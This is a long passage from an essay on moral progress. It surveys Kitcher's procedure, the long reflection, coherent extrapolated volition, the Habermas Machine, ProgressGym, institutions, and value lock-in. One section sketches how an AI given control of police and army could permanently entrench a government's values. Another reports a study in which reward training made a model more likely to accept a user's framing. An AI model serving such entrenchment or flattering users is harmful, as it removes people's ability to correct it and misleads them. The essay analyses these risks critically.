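The definition faces a problem when nobody complains. Kitcher discusses societies in which even the women accept that women should not pursue the lives open to men. He says such societies should review their restrictions periodically, whether or not anyone objects. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that his definition can't justify this rule. If moral problems begin with complaints, there is nothing for the review to find when nobody has complained. If there is something to find, some standard outside the procedure makes it a problem. The essay favors giving up the duty to look, because people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by being told.

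That would be a serious drawback. The infibulated women in Sudan who described 15 minutes as a normal time to urinate had not complained about it. Kitcher's method might still help them, because its participants must be well informed, and a woman who learned how quickly others urinate might start to object. Information will help less if people know about the alternatives but were raised not to want them.

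The essay also questions why the results of the procedure should matter morally. People who want to avoid the conflicts that limited sympathy causes have a practical reason to use the procedure, but someone can still ask whether avoiding those conflicts is all that morality is for.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best. He and William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. People would postpone irreversible choices, such as how to divide up other galaxies. Ord expects moral philosophy to be central, but he also wants scientists, economists and others to determine which futures are possible.

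Neither philosopher gives an exact rule for turning the debate into a decision. If moral views tend to converge, a long period of reflection could end in broad agreement. If they drift, or settle at different fixed points like the agents in the equilibrium simulations, another thousand years of reflection might not bring agreement. Someone would then have to decide to stop, and people who expected to win the argument later would have a reason to object.

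Someone would also have to stop impatient groups from going ahead. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take a powerful world government, which might do more harm than the mistakes it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill himself considers a true long reflection unlikely and treats it as an ideal that societies can approximate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a goal for an AI far more intelligent than its makers. They would have it predict what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than give it a list of values. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together.

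Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's wishes would agree, so the AI was to act only where they "cohere rather than interfere". It would need less agreement to stop people from making a terrible mistake than to steer them towards one particular future. If the AI predicted that people would not want it to carry out their predicted wishes, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down.

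For example, suppose the AI predicts that after reflection 99% of people would want to end torture, while 55% would want to fill distant galaxies with blissful minds and 45% would object. The AI could act against torture and leave the galaxies alone. The proposal therefore requires only some convergence. Helen and David, the two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of experience, would not have to settle their dispute.

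The AI's designers would still have to choose how much agreement is enough for it to act. Inaction isn't neutral, because if slaveholders and slaves still disagreed after reflection, an AI that did nothing would leave slavery in place. The designers would also have to decide what counts as improving a person, which is Carlsmith's problem of which idealised self has authority. And nobody could check the AI's prediction, because the idealised people whose wishes it describes would never exist.

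### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a more modest system and tested it on real people, as they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

In a typical session, five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system treats these predictions as votes. The participants, who never talk to one another, then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner in writing and rank the revised versions.

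The system can use the Schulze method, a voting rule that favours statements most people can live with. Suppose five people rank three options for the voting age. Two prefer lowering it for all elections, then lowering it only for local elections, then keeping it as it is. Two others rank these options in the opposite order. The fifth prefers the local option, then lowering the age for all elections. Only one person puts the local option first, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two. The Schulze method chooses an option that wins every such comparison if there is one.

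The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat professional mediators.

Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the groups' views converged. A group in which four people agree with a position and one disagrees has an agreement score of 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. The score rose by about eight points on average after sessions with the machine, but did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged about as much, so having a good mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

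The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, although the evidence was weak for the last three in the table.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
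| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that biased statements from the machine had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard from no experts, unlike participants in deliberative polls. The machine also doesn't check facts, so five people with the same false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it.

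*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay, considers how to include more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine could combine the tables' statements in stages. The essay warns that large groups might get bland statements, and that the machine may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. But the representatives might reach agreement without the people they represent changing their minds.

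Critics have also questioned the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that designing a machine to maximise consensus reflects a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The follow-up essay's account of "common ground" partly addresses this, because a group's statement can also set out exactly what its members disagree about. The system still selects statements people are likely to endorse, which are not always the ones that would make them think hardest.

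### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *ProgressGym*, a set of texts, models and tests for studying moral change over centuries, because they worry that AI systems learn the moral mistakes of their own time and then reinforce them in millions of users. They want AI to learn how moral views improve as well as what people currently believe.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and speeches from 1221 to 2022, then further trained modern language models on the text of each century. This produced 18 models, one small and one large for each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. They scored each model on 19 aspects of its values, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews.

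The framework sets an AI three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of each century as it arrives.
- Predict: come as close as possible to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: interact with the human stand-in, whose values change in response, and help it move towards later values.

Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they appear. The other extends past trends and trains the AI on the projected preferences. For example, if support for an opinion rose from 20% to 40% over one century, a simple projection would put it at 60% after the next.

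Predicting change was no better overall than following it. With one standard training method, retraining scored highest on Follow (7.03) and Predict (31.68), while a more complex kind of projection scored highest on Coevolve (38.96, against 36.65 for retraining). With another training method, projection scored highest on Follow and Predict, while retraining scored highest on Coevolve, where projection had damaged the AI so badly that it could not complete the task. The simplest kind of projection never came first. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

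A deeper problem is that on Predict, an AI gains the most by resembling the latest centuries, whatever their values are. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but calling this score a "measure of progress" assumes that later values are better. If Nazi Germany had won the Second World War and its values had spread, an AI could have earned a high score by predicting them. The test can measure how well an AI forecasts moral change, but someone has to judge separately whether the change is an improvement.

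The texts are almost all in English, and the people who wrote and published them were not typical of their time. Qiu and colleagues also found that their historical models reflected past trends in values only to a limited extent. Each began as a modern model, so it had already learned what people think today.

Other researchers have since trained models on old text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from old texts, including ones published before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asks people to predict the moral verdicts of a model trained on English text from before 1930. These models have much less information about later views, but they can't recover what nobody wrote down. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how accurately models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased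 sample of past behaviour. A model trained on the publications of a slaveholding society would learn far more from slaveholders than from slaves.

### Managing disagreement instead of ending it

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject the hope behind many of these proposals that moral reasoning will converge. They think much work on AI safety assumes that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would all arrive at the same ethics. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", and their main example is coherent extrapolated volition. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to build a different but consistent geometry.

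Leibo and colleagues point out that many disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. Communities also judge arguments by different standards, such as experiments, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders, so there may be no neutral way to say whose reasoning is better. People who try to put a single correct ethics into practice may be tempted to coerce dissenters because they see them as simply mistaken.

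They would therefore treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway. Courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise already let people cooperate without sharing values. For AI, they recommend systems that adapt to their context. For example, an offensive joke might be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support. They also want these systems to let communities shape the rules, keep learning from feedback and answer to many centres of authority.

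A defender of convergence can answer that nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, so disagreement among educated people today doesn't show where such reflection would lead. Leibo and colleagues also concede that better information and discussion can settle some disputes, and that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes. They regard these norms as products of history rather than timeless truths, but the norms are still a form of convergence, and Yudkowsky's AI would act only on agreement.

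Managing conflict well can also preserve an injustice. For decades the US Congress kept the peace over slavery with bargains such as the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. Enslaved people had no say in these bargains. Leibo and colleagues could reply that power should be spread widely enough to include everyone. That is a good answer, but many slaveholders rejected this moral principle, so at some point its supporters must persuade their opponents or overrule them.

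Leibo and colleagues make a stronger case when they advise against building systems that work only if everyone eventually agrees. Institutions that manage conflict are useful whether or not views converge, and they give people time to keep arguing.

### The case for and against formal procedure

People can test which steps of a formal procedure matter by removing one and comparing the results. To find out whether written criticism improved the group statements, Tessler and colleagues ran a version of the machine that didn't use it. Participants preferred the statements that took the criticism into account. By contrast, nobody could rerun the Second Vatican Council without the American bishops to see whether it would still have endorsed religious liberty.

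Writing down the steps can also expose weak reasoning. *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, an online post, proposes software for drawing "normative maps", which would link a person's principles, intuitions and trusted sources and record how confident she is in each. The software could warn her that two of her judgments conflict, or that five experts she relies on all base their opinion on the same study. But the post warns that people could use a map to justify what they already believe, and that a popular map could become more influential than it deserves.

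The results of these procedures depend on which questions and complaints their designers include. For the Habermas Machine, a language model generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That was reasonable for an experiment, but the complaint a society finds most offensive may also be the most important for it to hear. Designers may also miss a complaint because it has no name yet. Before women in Ithaca settled on the term "sexual harassment" in 1975, a questionnaire about working conditions could easily have omitted it.

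A procedure can also reward something that is easier to measure than good moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on moral dilemmas by rewarding the arguments that an automated judge chose as best. The model's verdicts became more decisive and depended less on the order in which it read the material. But it also became more likely to accept a user's framing of a situation, and worse at identifying the morals of fables. Someone measuring only consistency would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved.

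The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States show that people can correct a formula when they are able to challenge it. In the early 2000s, the system gave weight to time on the waiting list and to the extra years a patient could expect to live. Critics objected that it might be unfair to older people and overlook how urgently some patients needed a transplant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that, after many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors and won wide praise from doctors and patients. The process took 20 years, too long for many of the people waiting for a kidney when it began.

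## What blocks moral change and what keeps it open

Critics of the American rules for allocating kidneys could publish their objections, and officials had to answer them. Many moral errors last longer because frightened people stop listening, rulers silence critics, nobody has seen another way of living, or the victims cannot complain. The same obstacles can undo progress. New technology might add another obstacle by letting one generation permanently impose its values on all later ones.

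### Insecurity and evolved limits

Some writers, whom Buchanan and Powell call evoconservatives, think evolution has set narrow limits on moral concern. In their view, our ancestors lived in small groups that competed for food and territory, and people who helped relatives and partners left more descendants than people who helped everyone. They conclude that we inherited this partiality, so a campaign for open borders or full animal rights demands more than human psychology can sustain.

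Many people already care about strangers and animals who can do nothing for them, and Buchanan and Powell argue that the evoconservative account cannot explain this. Their alternative is based on a comparison with water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect traces of predators in the water, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell think insecurity narrows people's moral concern in a similar way, with people developing hostility to outsiders if they grow up with signs of threat from other groups. Like armour, hostility has drawbacks, since it prevents trade, marriage and alliances with neighbours.

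As evidence, Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People from societies with developed markets tended to offer fairer shares. They also cite a correlation across cultures between infectious disease and hostility to outsiders. Neither finding isolates the effect of safety. Societies with large markets also differ from others in religion, schooling and government, and places with a lot of disease are often poor, close to each other and linked by a shared history.

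If hostility depends on threat, progress can reverse when threats return, or when people merely believe they have. Buchanan and Powell describe a Nazi manual that told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but apply it only to "racial comrades". Propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive an extremist radio station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, adds that tribal thinking makes ordinary political disputes look like supreme emergencies, which rules out compromise.

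Eugenics is harder to explain by insecurity. Eugenicists claimed that people with bad heredity were multiplying so fast that civilisation would collapse, and compared them to vermin and sewage. But Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure, while it was becoming one of the safest and richest countries in the world. Buchanan and Powell can reply that a belief in danger is enough. Almost every persecution comes with some claim of danger, though, so this reply makes their theory hard to test. They say philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the main standard for theories, and ask critics to judge theirs by how much it explains.

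Their remedies are to reduce disease and violence, encourage economic growth, build institutions through which groups benefit one another, and stop propagandists from spreading false alarms. They argue for these measures but do not test them. An experiment in Rwanda offers some evidence about the last. For a year, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. She reported in 2009 that the reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought their neighbours expected of them and made them more willing to cooperate and to voice disagreement, but did little to change their personal beliefs. So broadcasting can weaken the pressure to go along with hatred without persuading people that it is wrong.

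Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that needs safety and prosperity. Sauer points out that, if so, the poor and violent places that need it most are the least able to develop it, and the evoconservatives are right about those places. Some philosophers conclude that humanity needs drugs or genetic changes to make people more caring. Sauer would rather build institutions that require less caring. For example, millions of strangers cooperate to produce a pen without feeling anything for one another, because each of them gets paid.

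Sauer's answer works well for people who have something to trade and are free to refuse. But merchants on three continents also cooperated peacefully to buy and sell slaves. In a market, people can cooperate without caring about their trading partners, but they still have to decide whom the market must not harm.

### Unaccountable power and censorship

In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao Zedong to criticise the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that was already causing famine. Mao did not have to listen. He dismissed Peng and purged other critics, which gave everyone below him a reason not to tell him the truth. Frightened officials went on exaggerating the harvest, the state took grain that peasants needed to survive, and the famine continued until 1961.

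Free elections and a free press are the usual remedy. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a fairly free press do not have major famines, because journalists report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. India had repeated famines under British rule but no comparable disaster after independence. Yet Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those from China's great famine. Journalists and voters react much more strongly to a sudden catastrophe than to a harm that happens every day, which is a bad sign for the victims of routine practices, including farm animals.

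Elections can correct mistakes that voters notice, and they do not require people to agree beforehand about what is right. Sauer also values them because a politician who wants power for its own sake has to serve many people to get it. But elections give no direct protection to those who cannot vote. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives, whose members faced regular elections, refused even to discuss petitions against slavery.

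In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for tolerating opinions that most people consider wrong. The opinion may be true, it may be partly true, and even if it is false, people who never hear their own view challenged forget the reasons for it.

Experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s suggest that a dissenter can also help other people say what they think, even when the dissenter is wrong. Asch asked students to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students gave that wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one actor answered correctly, the students gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to about 9%, when the lone dissenter was even further from the truth than the majority. However, the students could see the correct answer for themselves, which made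 their task easier than answering a moral question.

As Anderson argued about slaveholders, power can distort moral judgment even without a censor. Buchanan and Powell repeat Alexis de Tocqueville's example of a letter by an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France. She was an affectionate grandmother, but she mentioned with approval that the authorities had broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged others. Tocqueville thought only an extreme distance between ranks could make someone who was so kind at home this indifferent to her neighbours.

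Discrimination can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. In a country that denies women an education, people will meet few learned women and may conclude that women are incapable of learning. Buchanan and Powell therefore think some injustices may have to shrink before people can recognise them fully. This is a reason to favour reforms that give excluded people a chance to show what they can do. Swiss men, for example, could watch women vote in Vaud for twelve years before approving women's suffrage nationwide.

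### Uniformity and experiments in living

Mill also wanted societies to permit "different experiments of living". People who have seen only one way of life cannot easily tell which of its hardships are avoidable. He credited Europe's progress to the variety of its peoples and customs, and feared that public opinion was making everyone alike.

Same-sex marriage is a good modern test of his idea. Massachusetts legalised it in 2004 and other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND reviewed twenty years of evidence and found no sign that legalisation had reduced marriage or increased divorce among different-sex couples. This answers the objection that the reform would weaken marriage, but not the objection that same-sex marriage is wrong whatever its effects.

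One of Mill's examples was Mormon polygamy. He thought it harmed women, but he opposed suppressing it by force as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. The right to leave protects people from a bad experiment, and outsiders can learn something about how the experiment is going when members leave. But leaving is much harder for someone who has no money or would lose her children, and a child raised in the community did not choose to join it. Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, also denied the benefits of liberty to peoples he called barbarians.

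Variety between regions can also protect an injustice. When Congress and the federal courts attacked racial segregation in the 1950s and 1960s, many White Southerners defended it as their region's way of life. Buchanan and Powell note that these defenders blamed "outside agitators" for the demand for change, which implied that Black Southerners were content. Local experiments are most useful when the people living under them can speak, vote and leave, and when a wider authority protects their basic rights. Someone has to decide which rights are basic, so even a society that welcomes moral variety takes a position on some moral questions.

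Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes MacAskill's call for a "morally exploratory world" that keeps its options open, with variety on a global scale. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill introduces the term "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. He suggests that in a viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. People could aim for viatopia without agreeing on an ideal society, but they would still have to agree to leave one another alone.

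### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Enslaved people, women and gay people won many of their rights by describing their own lives. Animals and future people cannot do that, but others have sometimes acted for them. Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later campaigners founded a society that paid inspectors to enforce it. Such laws mostly punished individual cruelty and left profitable practices alone.

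Several countries have since experimented with official guardians or with access to the courts.

| Place | Who acted for whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 1992–2010 | A public lawyer represented animals in cruelty cases | 70.5% of Swiss voters refused to extend the idea to other cantons in 2010, and Zurich dropped the post that year |
| Argentina, 2016 | Activists sued on behalf of Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo | A judge recognised her as having rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary |
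| New York, 2022 | Activists sued on behalf of Happy, an elephant in a zoo | The state's highest court ruled against them by 5 votes to 2 |
| Israel, 2001–2006 | A parliamentary commissioner examined bills for their effect on future generations | Parliament did not replace the first commissioner and later abolished the post |
| Hungary, 2008–2011 | An ombudsman investigated complaints on behalf of future generations | A new government merged the office into a general one and weakened it |
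| Wales, since 2016 | A commissioner advises public bodies but cannot overrule them | The office survives, and in 2019 the government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner opposed |
| Germany, 2021 | Young people challenged a climate law | The Constitutional Court ruled that it left too much of the burden until after 2030, and parliament set stricter targets |

A guardian who obstructs a government can expect it to try to abolish the post. The Welsh commissioner may have lasted because she could only advise. How much she achieved is also hard to judge, because Welsh ministers cited the motorway's cost as another reason for cancelling it. The German case succeeded partly because the people who brought it expected the law to harm them in their own lifetimes. Their interests overlapped with those of future people, but nobody alive in 2021 could claim that an event in 2300 would harm them.

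Voters sometimes help animals directly. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves kept for food. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Switzerland already had stricter rules than most countries, so the votes do not show that Californians care more about animals than the Swiss do. But the results fit the history of abolition, in which people supported reform more readily when they had to give up little.

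Any guardian also has to decide whom to represent and what they would want. Future people might prefer more wilderness or more wealth. Opponents of abortion believe they are defending people who cannot speak, while their critics deny that an early embryo is a person. A guardian with a veto could impose one side's answer on everyone. People with very different moral views could accept a guardian who can only investigate, publish evidence and demand a public reply, though such a guardian has less influence.

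Digital minds, if they ever exist, might talk fluently and still be unable to tell us what is good or bad for them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. If someone trained a system to say it was content or miserable, that statement would not be evidence of how it felt. Guardians for digital minds would need some other way to learn what was good or bad for them, and nobody yet knows how reliable such a method could be.

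### How institutions store moral gains

Sauer relies on institutions to preserve moral progress because he doubts that people themselves have become much better. He suspects that a very progressive modern person sent back to a morally backward age would soon adopt its prejudices. Each generation of children has to learn morality from the beginning, from stories, rules and other people's reactions, and by testing what they can get away with. If their parents have turned a moral insight into a law or a custom, the children can learn to follow it without rediscovering the reasons for it.

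Institutions can also make up for faults people still have. When an employer removes names from job applications, a prejudiced manager cannot act on some of his prejudices, even though he still holds them. Sauer compares constitutional limits on majorities to an empty fridge, which protects a weak-willed person.

Sauer gives institutions priority over attitudes because only institutions can carry many small improvements from one generation to the next. One could object that attitudes matter more, because people with racist attitudes would soon rebuild racist institutions if someone abolished them. Sauer accepts this but calls the argument a draw, because unjust institutions would also survive for a while if racist attitudes vanished overnight.

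Sauer admits that institutions change slowly. He also thinks they often work best when the people in them don't understand their purpose. This creates a risk that Mill would have recognised, because people who have forgotten why a rule exists can't tell when it has stopped being useful.

An institution can reduce this risk by recording objections along with decisions. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. Justice John Marshall Harlan published a dissent that called the Constitution "color-blind", and civil rights lawyers drew on it decades later. The court rejected segregation in schools in 1954. Publishing the dissent had preserved an argument against the court's earlier error, although it did not bring about the 1954 decision by itself.

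### Could values become permanent?

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. Forethought gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III tried to destroy the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but the Church could not prevent the Reformation two centuries later. Attempts to make values permanent can fail because rulers die, their successors want different things, foreigners invade, and inventions upset their plans.

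MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all of these causes of change. A dominant government could build an AI whose only goal was to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. The government could regularly compare the working system with an original copy to check that it still interpreted the constitution as first intended. Rulers might live indefinitely, or fill the government with copies of themselves. Parents might choose their children's values, and believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. If distant star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first might keep them forever.

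He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because people might be able to leave such a state but never choose to. He means an outcome that could easily have been different, would last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the future better or worse.

A government could achieve all this in stages. MacAskill imagines rulers who can secure power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, however long it is, they have about a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about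 an 81% chance of never losing power.

No government has ever reduced its risks in this way, so the argument rests on predictions about technology. The AI would have to remain loyal for thousands of years and apply its constitution to situations its authors never imagined. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, a writer who finds lock-in plausible calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also uncertain. He personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

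The temptation to entrench values is easier to predict. MacAskill notes that a liberal government might consider it reckless to leave open the possibility of fascists returning to power. Fascists could reason the same way about liberals.

### Feedback between people and language models

Values could also become entrenched without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a feedback loop to the worry behind ProgressGym. Language models may reinforce their users' opinions and then learn those same opinions from them again. People may mistake a model repeating their own views for independent support.

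Their mathematical model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes slightly inaccurate measurements and also consults the AI, which bases its estimate on what people believe. The AI gives people's beliefs a weight of λ₁ and people give the AI's beliefs a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

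(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

For example, suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12. The left side is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, so old beliefs gain 44% in weight each time they pass from people to the AI and back. Early mistakes soon outweigh all new measurements. If both weights are 0.08, the left side is 0.64, old beliefs fade, and people eventually find the right answer. The result depends on everyone forgetting that the AI learned from them. Qiu and colleagues also observe that people trust each opinion less as a group grows, so having many users does not make the false outcome inevitable.

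They then had a language model play 100 people who disagreed about a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the characters consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, opinions started divided and ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the characters received no new evidence, and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority.

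Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real life by analysing 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Did variety fall over time? | It fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new version arrived? | Yes, after all three updates on the main measure, though other measures did not always agree |
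| Did the most active users' messages become less varied after updates? | All six measures pointed that way, but only two clearly enough to rule out chance |

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know why variety fell after updates. People might have started using a new version for different tasks without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells some of its users. Under their model, it might also help if people knew how much of an AI's opinion came from people like themselves, because they could then give it less weight. Moral views formed from direct experience, or in communities that rarely consult the same AI, would be especially valuable as a check.

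### Protecting gains without protecting errors

The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity. Such bans on amendment can protect a grave wrong as well as they protect a principle that most people now admire. Other safeguards have a similar weakness.

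| Safeguard | How it helped | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The US Sedition Act, which punished criticism of the government, expired in 1801 | Congress renewed most of the surveillance powers it had made temporary after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Dispersed power | Some Swiss cantons gave women the vote before the country did | Appenzell Innerrhoden could refuse for 19 years after the national vote |
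| Strong courts | German judges protected young people from later climate burdens | American judges upheld segregation in 1896 |

An expiry date makes legislators vote on a law again, but they can renew it without rethinking it. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress meant this requirement to last five years but renewed it four times. The 2006 renewal kept a formula for selecting those states that relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013, partly because the data were old. The expiry date had repeatedly put a moral gain at risk without leading Congress to update the case for it.

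A made-up example helps show when strong protection is worth having. Suppose a society has 80 good rules and 20 bad ones. In calm times, people who are free to change the rules repeal 10% of the good ones and half of the bad ones. In a panic, they repeal half of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose a constitution then makes every repeal ten times less likely.

| Conditions | Extra good rules the constitution saves | Extra bad rules it saves |
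|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7.2 | 9 |
| Panic | 36 | 1.8 |

On these numbers, strong protection does more harm than good in calm times if a good rule and a bad one matter equally, but it is very valuable in a panic. A long delay could provide much of the benefit without making anything permanent. Sweden's parliament, for example, can change the constitution only by voting for the same text twice, with an election in between. A panic might pass in that time, and a good argument for reform should still hold after the election.

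MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the future. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in his series, suggests delaying the large-scale use of resources in space, so that a country with a temporary lead in technology can't turn it into permanent dominance. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one, just as a short period of rule might. People who had agreed to wait a few years before an irreversible decision could use that time to arrange a longer wait. But delay also prolongs existing injustice, so it is easier to defend delaying new, irreversible steps than delaying the repeal of a cruel law.

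The case for leaving decisions to later generations depends on how good their judgment will be. Stein writes in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill thinks future people will probably have more insight than we do. That may be true on average, but Germans in 1935 did not have more moral insight than Germans in 1925. Later generations therefore need the means to correct our mistakes and safeguards for periods when their own moral judgment gets worse.

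Free criticism, a peaceful way to remove rulers, the right to leave a community, and delays before irreversible decisions would help people correct what a wide range of moral views count as errors. These safeguards have the best claim to strong protection because losing them makes every other mistake harder to fix. They still favor some views over others, since someone who is certain that a sacred text contains the whole moral truth may see no point in tolerating its critics. They also allow correction but don't make it likely. A country could keep all of them for centuries and still farm animals as it does now.
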